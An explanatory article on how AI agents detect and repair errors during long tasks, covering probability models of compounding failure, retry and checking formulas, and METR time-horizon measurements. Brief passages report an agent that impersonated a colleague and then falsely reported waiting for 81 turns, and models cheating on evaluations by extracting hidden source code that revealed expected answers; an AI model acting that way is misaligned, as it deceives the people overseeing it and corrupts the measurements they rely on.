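# Error detection and recovery in long AI tasks: how repairing mistakes changes the odds of finishing

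## When every step must succeed: the multiplicative model of a long task

Error detection and recovery is an AI agent's ability to notice a mistake partway through a task, fix it and still finish. It matters most when tasks are long. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will seem competent on any single step, but it will get through thirty such steps without a mistake only about 4% of the time. Whether it finishes more often than that depends on how well it fixes its mistakes.

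A language-model agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that works in a loop. It receives a goal, chooses an action such as running a command or clicking a button, sees the result, and chooses again. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) represents each new action as depending on the goal and the whole record of earlier actions, their results and any reasoning the agent wrote down. One attempt from start to finish, with that record in order, is called a run or trajectory. The harness is the ordinary software around the language model that carries out the actions, stores notes and may retry a failed command. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, finds that the harness often limits how long a task an agent can complete more than the language model does.

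Many machine learning research tasks are long. Suppose a hospital asks an agent to test whether a new training method makes a classifier better at telling dangerous moles from harmless ones in photographs. The agent first prepares the data by removing unreadable photographs and splitting the rest into a training set, from which the classifier learns, and a test set, which it must not see until the end. The agent then writes the code, trains one classifier with each method, evaluates both on the test set, analyses whether the difference is larger than chance would produce, and writes a report. These are six stages, each with many actions. The boundaries between steps are partly a matter of choice. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) recommends defining each stage by a condition that somebody can check, not by a number of commands.

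### The product rule

Suppose a task takes n steps and the agent succeeds at each with probability p. In the multiplicative model, one failed step makes the whole task fail, so the agent finishes with probability p^n. At 90% per step, the chance of finishing ten steps is 0.9^10, or about 35%. At 99% per step, the chance falls more slowly, first dropping below one half at 69 steps. Reliability engineers multiply probabilities in the same way for a machine whose parts work in series, and such a machine can be less reliable than its worst part.

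When stages differ in difficulty, the model multiplies their separate success probabilities instead of using the same p for each. An agent with a 90% chance of success at each of six research stages has a 53% chance of completing the whole task. An agent with a 98% chance at five stages and a 60% chance at the other has a 54% chance. Their overall chances are almost the same, but the first agent needs help at every stage and the second at only one.

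The formula also runs backwards. Setting p^n equal to a target s and taking logarithms gives the number of steps at which the chance of finishing has fallen to s:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Success per step (p) | Chance of finishing 10 steps | Longest task finished at least half the time | Longest task finished at least 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 3 steps | none |
| 90% | 35% | 6 steps | 1 step |
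| 95% | 60% | 13 steps | 2 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 68 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 692 steps | 105 steps |

When step accuracy p is close to 1, ln(p) is close to −(1 − p), so the half-success length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length, and a gain of one percentage point adds more steps when accuracy is already high. Going from 80% to 81% raises the half-success length from 3.1 steps to 3.3, while going from 98% to 99% raises it from 34 to 69. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) builds its argument on this relationship. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% and then to 99.75% doubles the length each time, from 69 steps to 138 and then 276, but that progress would look like a plateau on a chart of short-task scores.

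Raising the required success rate from 50% to 90% makes the longest achievable task about 6.6 times shorter, whatever the value of p.

### What the rule assumes

The product holds only if every step is necessary, the steps succeed or fail independently, and nobody repairs an error. Peng and colleagues call p^n an "auditable null model", a baseline to compare with real runs, which they expect to fall above or below it.

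The multiplicative model assumes that every step is necessary, which is false when there is more than one way to reach the goal. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) gave agents chains of up to twenty small jobs, all of them requests to other programs, and compared the results with the product of the single-job success rates. On the twenty-job chains, the agents' pass rate was 33 percentage points higher than that product. Repair may not explain the whole gap, because agents could evidently finish without doing every job. On chains that at least one language model passed, the median successful run needed only 14 requests for twenty nominal jobs, and by design few of the later jobs depended on earlier ones.

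Whether or not the stages are independent, the chance of passing every stage equals the chance of passing stage one, times the chance of passing stage two given that stage one went well, and so on. This is the chain rule of probability. Independence becomes an assumption when somebody measures each stage on its own, from a clean start, and multiplies those numbers instead. They may be wrong for a real run, in which stage five begins with whatever stages one to four left behind. For instance, Sinha and colleagues found that some language models made more mistakes when the record contained their earlier mistakes.

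The rule can also fail when steps don't affect one another, if p is an average over tasks of different difficulty. Suppose half of an agent's ten-step tasks are so easy that it never slips, and on the other half it succeeds at each step 80% of the time. Its average success rate per step is 90%, which suggests it would finish 35% of tasks. It actually finishes 55%, because it completes all of the easy tasks and about a tenth of the hard ones. The hazard rate, which is the chance of failing at the next step given no failure so far, falls during a run here because a run that has survived eight steps is probably on an easy task. A single fixed p implies a constant hazard rate. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* applied that idea to AI agents, using human working time in place of steps. The philosopher Toby Ord, who proposed this, has since concluded in *Hazard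 Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the rate probably declines.

### From dead end to detour

If errors can be repaired, a wrong step delays the task instead of ending it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the length a task requires from the length of the actual run, since repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty. A long run may therefore mean that the task was long or that a short task went badly.

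The length of a detour depends mostly on when the agent notices its error. Suppose each of the six research stages takes an hour and the agent splits the data wrongly in the first. If it notices immediately, it splits the data again and finishes in seven hours. If it notices only after finishing the report, it must split the data again, retrain, re-evaluate, redo the analysis and rewrite the report. It can keep only the code, and the job takes eleven hours. With a budget of eight hours, the first agent succeeds and the second fails, although both noticed the error and knew how to correct it.

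An error can still be fatal if the agent runs out of budget, cannot undo the error (as when it has overwritten the only copy of a file), or never notices it. A crash stops the program with a message and is hard to miss, but many errors are silent. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026), a test that restarts agents just after real mistakes, gives the example of an agent that switches on roaming for the wrong phone line and receives a success message. According to the language-model judges in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), in 38.5% of the runs that contained a mistake, the agent never flagged the first one in its reasoning.

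Wang and colleagues recount a run in which nothing crashed. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

### Fault, error and failure

Computer engineers faced this problem long before language models, and they distinguish three things that people might call a "mistake". *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause, or presumed cause, of an error.

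In the mole study, suppose that the hospital has several photographs of each patient, and that one line of the agent's code randomly assigns photographs, rather than patients, to the training and test sets. That line is the fault. When it runs, photographs of the same mole end up in both sets, and this contaminated split is an error. It leads to a second error, a score of 94% instead of the 81% a clean test would give, because the classifier partly recognises moles it has already seen. The new training method happens to memorise individual moles better than the old one, so it scores higher. The failure occurs when the hospital receives a report with the false conclusion that the new method is better at spotting dangerous moles.

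The same line of code would do no harm in a collection with one photograph per patient. Avižienis and colleagues call such a fault dormant. They call an error latent until a message or signal indicates its presence, and they stress that many errors never lead to a failure, because something overwrites the bad state or nothing uses it. If the agent had dropped this data set for a better one, the inflated score would have done no harm.

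Research on agents uses these terms more loosely. Duan and colleagues adopt the definition of an error as an incorrect state, but they also count wrong actions, such as an incorrect tool call, as errors. This rarely causes trouble, but the interval between fault and failure matters because all recovery has to happen within it. Wang and colleagues measured that interval in failed runs of multi-agent systems. In their main collection, the fault entered a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the visible symptom appeared a median of 67% of the run later. A language model made these annotations, with no human check on agreement, and a sample of failed runs leaves out errors caught early.

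### Noticing, locating, repairing, resuming

Recovery has four parts, and an agent can fail at any of them. In the classical scheme from *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, by Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, the system detects an error, diagnoses the location and type of its cause, removes the error from its state, and prepares to run again. For an agent, we can call these steps noticing, locating, repairing and resuming.

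Duan and colleagues describe an example from a travel website. At step 3 the agent clicks the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, and at step 4 it types "SEA" there. It recognises the problem at step 5, two steps after the wrong click. It takes three more steps to recover, reopening the airline's page and resuming the search at step 8.

In the mole study, the agent might first suspect that 94% is too good without knowing what is wrong. As Randell, Lee and Treleaven wrote in *Reliability Issues in Computing System Design* (1978), a detected error is "only a symptom of the fault that caused it", and many other faults could have produced the same symptom. The agent has to find out whether the score comes from a contaminated split, a bug in the code that computes accuracy, or a test set that contains only easy cases.

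Repair involves both fixing the fault and correcting the errors it caused. In a database example from Randell and colleagues, replacing a faulty program repairs the fault, but somebody still has to correct the wrong entries it left behind. Similarly, if an agent fixes the splitting code but leaves the old 94% in its results file, the number may still end up in the report. The classical scheme offers three methods for clearing the bad state. Rollback returns the system to a checkpoint, a state saved before the error. Rollforward builds a new state without the error, for example by moving every patient who appears in both sets into the training set and training again. Compensation uses redundant information in the damaged state, as when the agent rebuilds a garbled table of scores from the logs of the individual training runs.

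Some recoveries skip part of this process. Duan and colleagues describe an agent that keeps switching between two product pages after learning that only one product meets the requirements. It eventually picks that product and moves on, with no sign that it recognised the loop as an error.

An AI can still fail a task after repairing an error, when it only has to resume the original work. In experiments on customer-service tasks by Dokme and colleagues, the language model Llama-3.3-70B received a description of its error and guidance on how to repair it. It corrected 26% of the errors but completed none of the recoveries. A complete recovery also required it to finish the task, tell the customer about the error and follow the company's rules.

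## The mathematics of a chain that can detect and repair errors

An agent that can repair its errors must still eventually get every necessary step right, but it has more than one chance at each. How much the extra chances help depends on what happens after an error. The models below all use the example of a task with ten necessary steps, where the agent's first attempt at each step succeeds with probability p = 0.9. Without repair, the agent finishes this task 35% of the time.

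### One check and one repair per step

Suppose the agent checks its work once after each step and tries to correct anything that the check flags. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, describes this arrangement with four probabilities:

- the catch rate c, the probability that the check flags a real error
- the repair rate r, the probability that the agent fixes an error once the check has flagged it
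- the false-alarm rate f, the probability that the check flags correct work
- the breakage rate b, the probability that a needless correction damages correct work

A step can end well in two ways. The agent may do it correctly, with probability p, and then not ruin it. Ruining correct work takes both a false alarm and a damaging correction, which happen together with probability fb. Or the agent may do the step wrongly, with probability 1 − p, and then catch and repair the error, with probability cr. Adding the two gives the new chance of success per step, p′:

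p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

The chance of finishing n steps becomes (p′)^n.

Suppose the check catches 80% of errors and raises no false alarms, and the agent repairs 75% of the errors caught. The recovery rate, cr, is then 60%. Success per step rises from 90% to 96%, and the chance of finishing ten steps rises from 35% to 66%. The longest task the agent finishes at least half the time grows from 6 steps to 16.

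Without false alarms, repair reduces the error rate per step from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − cr), so the achievable length grows by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − cr). A recovery rate cr of 60% multiplies the length by about 2.5, a rate of 80% by 5, and a rate of 90% by 10, so repairing the last few errors adds the most length.

Because the catch rate c and the repair rate r multiply, improving the lower one helps more. Dastidar measured a catch rate of about 20% and a repair rate of about 75% in his company's spreadsheet agent. He calculated that better catching could add up to 8 percentage points to the agent's score, and better repair at most half a point.

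### When checking makes things worse

The repair pass helps only if p′ is greater than p, which means that

(1 − p)cr > pfb

The left side is the share of steps that the agent rescues, and the right side is the share that it ruins. Rearranging the inequality gives a break-even accuracy of cr/(cr + fb). Checking helps an agent whose p is below this value and harms one whose p is above it.

Suppose the check in the example also flags 10% of correct work, and half of the needless corrections do damage. The break-even accuracy is then 92%. An agent with p = 0.9 still gains a little, finishing 41% of ten-step tasks instead of 35%. An agent with p = 0.99 would finish 90% without the check but only 58% with it, because it makes so few errors that the needless corrections do more harm than the useful ones do good. A check that helped last year's language model can therefore harm a better one, even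 if the check has not gotten worse.

An experiment in *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) came close to the break-even point. A language model answered about 28% of 1,319 questions correctly on its first pass. A detector flagged 540 of its answers, and 473 of those were wrong. But replacing every flagged answer with a second attempt corrected only 58 of the 473 wrong answers and made 50 of the 67 correct ones wrong. The net gain of 8 questions was too small to distinguish from chance.

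In the formula, cr was about 6% and fb about 14%, so the break-even accuracy was 31%, barely above the model's own. If the model had been right half the time, with the same rates, the second attempts would have lowered its score. Better detection alone would not have helped much, because the model could repair only 12% of the errors the detector flagged. The paper estimates that a perfect detector with the same 540 retries would have raised the score by about 66 questions.

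### Retrying until the check accepts

The agent can discard flagged work instead of correcting it, return to the state before the step, and try again until the result passes the check. In the study of dangerous moles from the previous section, it might split the photographs again whenever a check finds the same patient in both the training and test sets.

The check accepts a correct attempt with probability 1 − f and a wrong one with probability 1 − c. On any one attempt, the agent therefore produces accepted, correct work with probability p(1 − f), and accepted, wrong work with probability (1 − p)(1 − c). Call the sum of these A, the chance that an attempt ends the step. A rejected attempt puts the agent back where it started, with the same odds as before, so it has no effect on the mix of right and wrong work that eventually gets through. The probability that accepted work is correct is

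p(1 − f) / [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − c)]

and the average number of attempts is 1/A.

With c = 0.8 and no false alarms, A is 0.92, and 97.8% of accepted attempts are correct. The agent finishes ten steps without an error about 80% of the time, using an average of 1.09 attempts per step. This is higher than the repair pass's 66% because a new attempt succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 75% for a repair, and because the check also covers new attempts but did not cover repairs.

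False alarms do much less harm here because they waste some effort but don't replace good work with damaged work. If the check flags 10% of correct work, ten-step success falls only from 80% to 78%, and the average number of attempts rises to 1.20. Retrying improves on a single unchecked attempt whenever the check flags wrong work more often than correct work (c > f), so there is no longer a break-even accuracy.

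The main limit on retrying is that more retries do not make an accepted step more likely to be correct, since the number of retries does not appear in the formula for accepted work. Before the check, the odds that a step is correct are 9 to 1. Acceptance multiplies these odds by (1 − f)/(1 − c), which is 5 in the example, so they become 45 to 1. One accepted step in 46 is therefore wrong, and the agent will never retry it because the check has approved it. Even with unlimited retries, the agent gets all ten steps right only 80% of the time. Raising that to 95% requires a check that catches about 95% of errors instead of 80%.

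The same limit appears in *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026), which gave two small language models, Ornith and Gemma, 72 tasks. A model got another attempt only if a public check rejected its answer, and final tests graded the results. The public check accepted 54 of Ornith's first answers, but 17 of those failed the final tests. Because those 17 got no second attempt, Ornith could have completed at most 55 of the 72 tasks, or 76%, even if it had fixed every rejected answer. Gemma had 9 wrongly accepted first answers, which capped it at 88%.

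### A limited number of attempts

Real agents run out of money or time, so suppose that the agent may attempt each step at most k times. If the check is perfect, the agent fails only when all k attempts fail, and its chance of success at the step is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With an imperfect check, the chance of success is the probability that accepted work is correct, multiplied by the probability that the check accepts at least one of k attempts, 1 − (1 − A)^k, where A is the probability that it accepts any given attempt. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) studies a parallel version, in which a system draws several answers at once and submits a random one that a verifier accepts. If the attempts are independent, the success probability is the same, but the parallel version makes every attempt even when the verifier would accept the first.

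| Attempts allowed per step | Ten-step success with a perfect check | Ten-step success if the check misses one error in five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 2 | 90% | 75% |
| 3 | 99% | 80% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 80% |

Most of the benefit comes from the second attempt. After the third, only a better check can help.

### Older versions of the same result

A 1975 paper from Newcastle introduced the "recovery block", which built the retry model into programs (Randell and Xu, 2025, *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations*). The paper, reprinted in *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (Randell, 1978), addressed errors caused by flaws in a program's design as well as occasional hardware malfunctions.

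A recovery block consists of an acceptance test and two or more different ways of doing the same job. The program runs the preferred method and applies the test. If the result fails, the program restores its earlier state and runs the next method. In *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques*, a 1983 report for NASA, Melliar-Smith gives the example of sorting a list of numbers. The test requires the list to be in order and its sum to be unchanged. This takes less computation than confirming that every original number is still there, but it would miss an error that turned 2 and 5 into 3 and 4.

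Melliar-Smith also calculated the reliability of such programs. When errors are rare, the chance that one escapes from a simple recovery block is about the chance of making it times the chance that the test misses it, or (1 − p)(1 − c) in the symbols used here. This result doesn't depend on the number of alternative methods, as long as there are at least two. He concluded that very reliable systems need very accurate tests, and he doubted that tests of whether a result was merely "acceptable" would be good enough.

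In 1952 lectures published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, John von Neumann proposed voting instead of checking: building a network in triplicate and taking the majority output. If each copy is wrong with probability η, at least two of the three are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. For η = 0.1 this is 2.8%, so voting on each step would let the example agent finish ten steps 75% of the time. It would need three attempts at every step, compared with an average of 1.09 for retrying.

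The component that counts the votes can fail too. Von Neumann showed that if it fails with a probability of one sixth or more, repeated voting cannot contain the errors, and the chance of a correct output drifts towards one half. Even below that threshold, a system with a single output line can be no more reliable than the last component to act. He avoided this limit by carrying each message on a large bundle of lines and regularly bringing the lines back towards the majority value. The limit still applies to an agent that writes one final report which nobody checks.

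### Errors that stay hidden for a while

The repair pass and the retry rule give the agent one chance to catch each error, immediately after the step that caused it. In practice an agent may notice a bad data split three steps later, when a score looks too good. Wang and colleagues describe this with a chain of three states. A run is clean if it contains no uncorrected error, contaminated if it contains one that the agent could still repair, and failed if the damage is irreversible. At each step, the run moves between states with fixed probabilities:

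| State now | Clean next | Contaminated next | Failed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 − q | q | 0 |
| Contaminated | ρ | 1 − ρ − φ | φ |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Here q is the chance that a new error enters a clean run, ρ (rho) is the chance that a contaminated run recovers at a given step, and φ (phi) is the chance that it fails irreversibly. In the mole study, the run becomes contaminated when the agent splits the data wrongly, and it fails when the hospital acts on the resulting report.

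Wang and colleagues illustrate the chain with q = 0.03, φ = 0.05 and a run of 100 steps. An agent that never recovers from contamination has about a 10% chance of avoiding irreversible failure, compared with about 60% for one that recovers with probability 0.25 at each step. These values are invented, but the chain shows how recovery can produce such a large gain.

A contaminated run leaves that state either by recovering or by failing. The share of errors that end in failure is therefore φ/(ρ + φ), which is one in six when ρ = 0.25. On average, the run goes through six errors before one proves fatal. Each error takes an average of 1/q, or 33.3, clean steps to appear and 1/(ρ + φ), or 3.3, steps to resolve. Six rounds of 36.7 steps make 220 steps before failure, compared with 53 if the agent never recovers. In general,

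average steps before irreversible failure = (q + ρ + φ) / (qφ)

One failure every 220 steps corresponds to a hazard rate of about 1/220 per step. When q is much smaller than ρ + φ, it can be dropped from the sum, which leaves a simpler approximation:

hazard rate ≈ qφ / (ρ + φ)

This is the chance of a new error times the chance that it ends in failure. The table compares it with the exact result.

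| Chance of recovery per contaminated step (ρ) | Share of errors that end in recovery | Avoids irreversible failure for 100 steps | Same, by the approximate hazard | Clean after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 11% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 31% | 22% | 23% |
| 0.10 | 67% | 44% | 37% | 36% |
| 0.25 | 83% | 64% | 61% | 58% |
| 0.50 | 91% | 77% | 76% | 73% |

The approximation works if errors arise much more slowly than they resolve, and if the run is much longer than a typical error lasts. A run starts without errors, so its hazard rate is zero at the first step and takes time to reach its long-run level. Without recovery, neither condition holds well. An error lasts an average of 20 steps before it becomes fatal, and many runs reach step 100 with an unresolved error.

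When recovery is much more likely than failure at each contaminated step, the hazard is close to qφ/ρ. Doubling an agent's recovery rate then reduces the hazard about as much as halving its error rate.

An agent can avoid irreversible failure and still not succeed. In the ten-step example, with q = 0.1, ρ = 0.25 and φ = 0.05, the agent avoids irreversible failure in 91% of runs, but only 68% of runs end clean. Another 23% end with an error that the agent could have repaired if it had continued. If it hands over the work at that point, those runs fail too.

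Using such a chain on real agents requires estimating its probabilities from records of runs. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) does this by grouping similar steps into states, counting how often runs move from one state to another, and testing whether a chain with fixed probabilities fits. In simulated records of seven agent systems, the fitted chains predicted the success rates of held-out runs to within about 5 percentage points at every length. The paper leaves records from standard agent benchmarks for later work. The grouping may use features such as the tool, a retry flag or an error code. A silent error may change none of these, so the chain could count a contaminated run as clean.

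### What the models assume

The retry formulas assume that attempts at the same step are independent, so they would be far too optimistic if the agent kept failing for the same reason. Suppose one step in ten is impossible for the agent and the other nine are trivial. The agent retries each impossible step until the check accepts a bad result, so its average success per step stays at 90%. If the impossible steps occur at random, it finishes 35% of ten-step tasks, the same as without a check, while the retry formula predicts 80%.

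*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found a milder version of this in programming tasks, where unit tests served as the check. Models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts went mostly to hard tasks, on which wrong programs were more likely to pass the tests. If a wrong program is worse than no program, extra attempts can eventually do more harm than good.

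Melliar-Smith similarly concluded that a recovery block offers no protection if the same misunderstanding of the job affects every alternative method and the acceptance test. A language model that checks its own work has a similar weakness, because whatever led it to make an error may also lead it to approve the result.

A failed attempt may also make the next one worse. Wang and colleagues report that edits by GPT-4 in SWE-agent, an early coding agent, eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Difficult edits are more likely to fail in the first place, so the failure may not have caused the whole drop. Whatever the cause, if second attempts in the ten-step example succeed 57% of the time instead of 90%, the chance of finishing with two attempts per step and a perfect check falls from 90% to 64%. A failed attempt may also make the next one better,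 for example when an error message names the missing file, and then the formula underestimates the chance of finishing.

Retrying also assumes that the agent can restore the state in which the step began. If it can't, the next attempt starts with the damage left by the last one, and success will be less likely than the model predicts. Wang and colleagues cite a test called UndoBench, in which an agent sent a request and lost the reply confirming that it had worked. Simply retrying duplicated the effect in 53% of trials. When several programs depend on one another, restoring one may force the others to go back as well. Randell and Xu recall that a single error could in this way leave all the programs unable to recover, which they call the domino effect.

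Restoring an agent's earlier state, even perfectly, does not help if that state still contains the cause of the error. Wang and colleagues used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs. It labelled 35 as fixable by returning the agent to its state just before the error. It attributed 56 others to faults in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so the restored agent would probably have repeated the mistake. Nobody reran the agents to test these labels.

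Finally, all three models assume constant rates. If the agent makes more errors as the run goes on, or after earlier errors, it will finish less often than they predict. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), the language model Qwen3 30B completed 76% of short tasks but 22% of tasks about four times as long, where the product rule would give 33%. This shortfall means that steps in the long tasks failed more often on average. The paper attributes it to correlation between errors at different steps, but correlation alone, with the same average error rate, would make an error-free run more likely, because the errors would cluster in fewer runs.

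A single average recovery rate can make an agent look much safer than it is when some errors are harder to recover from than others. In the three-state chain with ρ = 0.25, 64% of runs avoid irreversible failure for 100 steps. Now suppose half of the errors are conspicuous, with a recovery chance of 0.5 per step, and the other half are silent, with no chance of recovery. The average across new errors is still 0.25, but only about 28% of runs avoid irreversible failure. The agent quickly clears the conspicuous errors, while the silent ones remain until they make the run fail irreversibly.

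Variation between tasks has the opposite effect. As in the previous section's mixture of easy and hard tasks, the hazard rate falls during a run, so a constant rate estimated from the early steps overstates the risk of long runs. This matters especially for very long runs. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) argues that a robot learning without anybody resetting its surroundings will inevitably end up in an irreversible state, such as having dropped an object out of reach, unless it can avoid the danger completely. That is true if the hazard stays above some fixed level, however low, but not if the hazard falls fast enough. For example, a robot with a 5% chance of disaster at the first step, and a chance that halves at each later step, has about a 90% chance of never meeting disaster.

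## Success rates against task length

If an agent's errors compound and it never repairs them, its success rate should fall according to the product rule as tasks get longer. Several researchers have therefore plotted success against task length and tried to infer from the curve's shape whether agents recover from their mistakes.

### METR's time horizon

The most widely used data come from METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR's fitted curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading language model, at just under an hour.

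To find the horizon, METR gives the agent more than a hundred programming, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, several times each, and fits the curve

success at length t = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, β was about 1, so doubling a task's length from h to 2h reduced predicted success from 50% to 33%.

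The paper attributed the growth of horizons since 2019 mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, together with better reasoning and tool use. Part of the evidence was a comparison of failed runs, in which METR attributed 12 of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4 to repeating an action that had already failed, compared with 2 of 32 by the later model o1. Apparently o1 got stuck less often after an error, but it gave up too early in 16 of its failed runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4. Counts of failures also leave out every run in which an agent made an error and repaired it, so they can't be used to calculate a recovery rate.

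Time horizons have since become too long for METR's tasks to measure well. In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, using a suite with no task longer than 30 hours. METR's regularly updated list of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating, such as extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

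The March note also shows that the data only loosely determine the shape of the curve. If Opus 4.6 had succeeded in every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated 50% horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9 despite the better performance, because the fitted curve would have been steeper. Fitting other reasonable curves shortens the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and lengthens their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

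### From a half-life to a falling hazard

Under Ord's half-life hypothesis, an agent has a fixed chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. Doubling the task's length therefore squares the success rate, so an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks should complete 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks.

In the half-life essay, Ord found that a constant-hazard curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many necessary subtasks and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. The curve fitted human results less well. People succeeded at about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours and more than 20% of those that took 12 hours, where a constant hazard would predict only 0.4%. (The essay gives 6.25%, which is the prediction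 for six hours.) Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks, but also that pooling people of different abilities could produce the same pattern.

In January 2026 Hamilton (2026) refitted the data with the Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying how long patients or machine parts survive:

success at length t = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

The scale parameter λ (lambda) stretches or shrinks the whole curve. The shape parameter k determines how the hazard changes with length. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is Ord's. If k is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for a car part that wears out. If k is below 1, the hazard falls, as it does for a newborn animal, which is most at risk in its first weeks. With k = 0.6, the hazard drops by 24% each time the length doubles.

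Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every language model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models, compared with about 0.37 for people. Newer models had much longer scales, but their k showed no clear trend. Ord gave up the assumption of a constant hazard because k was consistently below 1 across models.

The table shows how much k matters for agents that all have a 50% horizon of one hour.

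| Task length | Constant hazard (k = 1) | k = 0.6, within the range for agents | k = 0.37, as for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

A lower k raises the success rate on very long tasks but lowers it on short ones. With a constant hazard (k = 1), the agent could do tasks of up to 52 seconds with 99% reliability, but with k = 0.6 the limit would be about 3 seconds. Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does, and that the data are not sufficient to show which is right.

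Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fit better for seven models and METR's curve for another seven. The choice of curve matters little for judging whether the hazard falls, because METR's curve also implies a falling hazard when β is 1 or less. When METR tested various curves on tasks left out of the fitting, giving every model the same steepness produced the best predictions. The data therefore seem too thin to show how the curve's shape differs between models.

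### Is a falling hazard a sign of recovery?

The mathematics does not support Hamilton's interpretation of k as a measure of recovery. Hamilton takes the low values of k as a sign that agents succeed by overcoming problems as they go, and the lower human value as a sign that people correct errors better.

In the three-state chain from the previous section, an agent that recovers at a constant rate soon has a constant hazard. Better recovery lowers that hazard, which lengthens the scale λ and leaves k close to 1. The hazard falls during a run only if errors become rarer or recovery becomes easier, perhaps because the agent has come to understand the code it is working on. A constant hazard would not have shown that agents recover badly, because an agent that repairs 90% of its errors can also have a constant hazard, at a tenth of the level it would have if it repaired none.

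As the first section showed, the hazard also falls across a mixture of easy and hard tasks, even with no recovery. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and that the agent has an 80% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 20% chance for a hard one. The hazard is constant within each group, and every error is fatal. The agent then completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 34% of two-hour tasks, 21% of four-hour tasks and 8% of eight-hour tasks. These are almost exactly the figures for k = 0.6.

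METR's repeated runs show that its tasks are mixed in this way. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and sometimes succeeded at the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance on every task, all six runs would have the same result on only about 3% of tasks, rather than two thirds.

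Noise in the measured task lengths also flattens the fitted curve, which lowers k. METR estimates that 80% of individual human completion times fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks of between one and four hours, the lengths that mattered most in 2025.

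### Evidence of a faster decline

Two studies report the opposite pattern, with success falling faster than the product rule predicts. *Beyond pass@1* covers 23,392 runs by ten language models on 396 tasks. In its main example, described in the previous section, Qwen3 30B completed 22.2% of long tasks against a predicted 33.0%.

That model is an exception, since eight of the ten models did better than predicted by the same rule, which raises the success rate on short tasks to the fourth power. Only Qwen3 30B and GLM-4.5 Air did worse. Mistral 24B, for example, completed 63% of long tasks against a prediction of 30%. Average success was slightly higher on the "very long" tasks (52%) than on the "long" ones (51%), although the "very long" tasks would take a person more time.

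The kind of task explains some of this. In software engineering, the average share of the work that agents completed fell from 0.90 on short tasks to 0.44 on very long ones. In document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight actions from an agent, while a software task that takes a person just as long needs 15 to 25.

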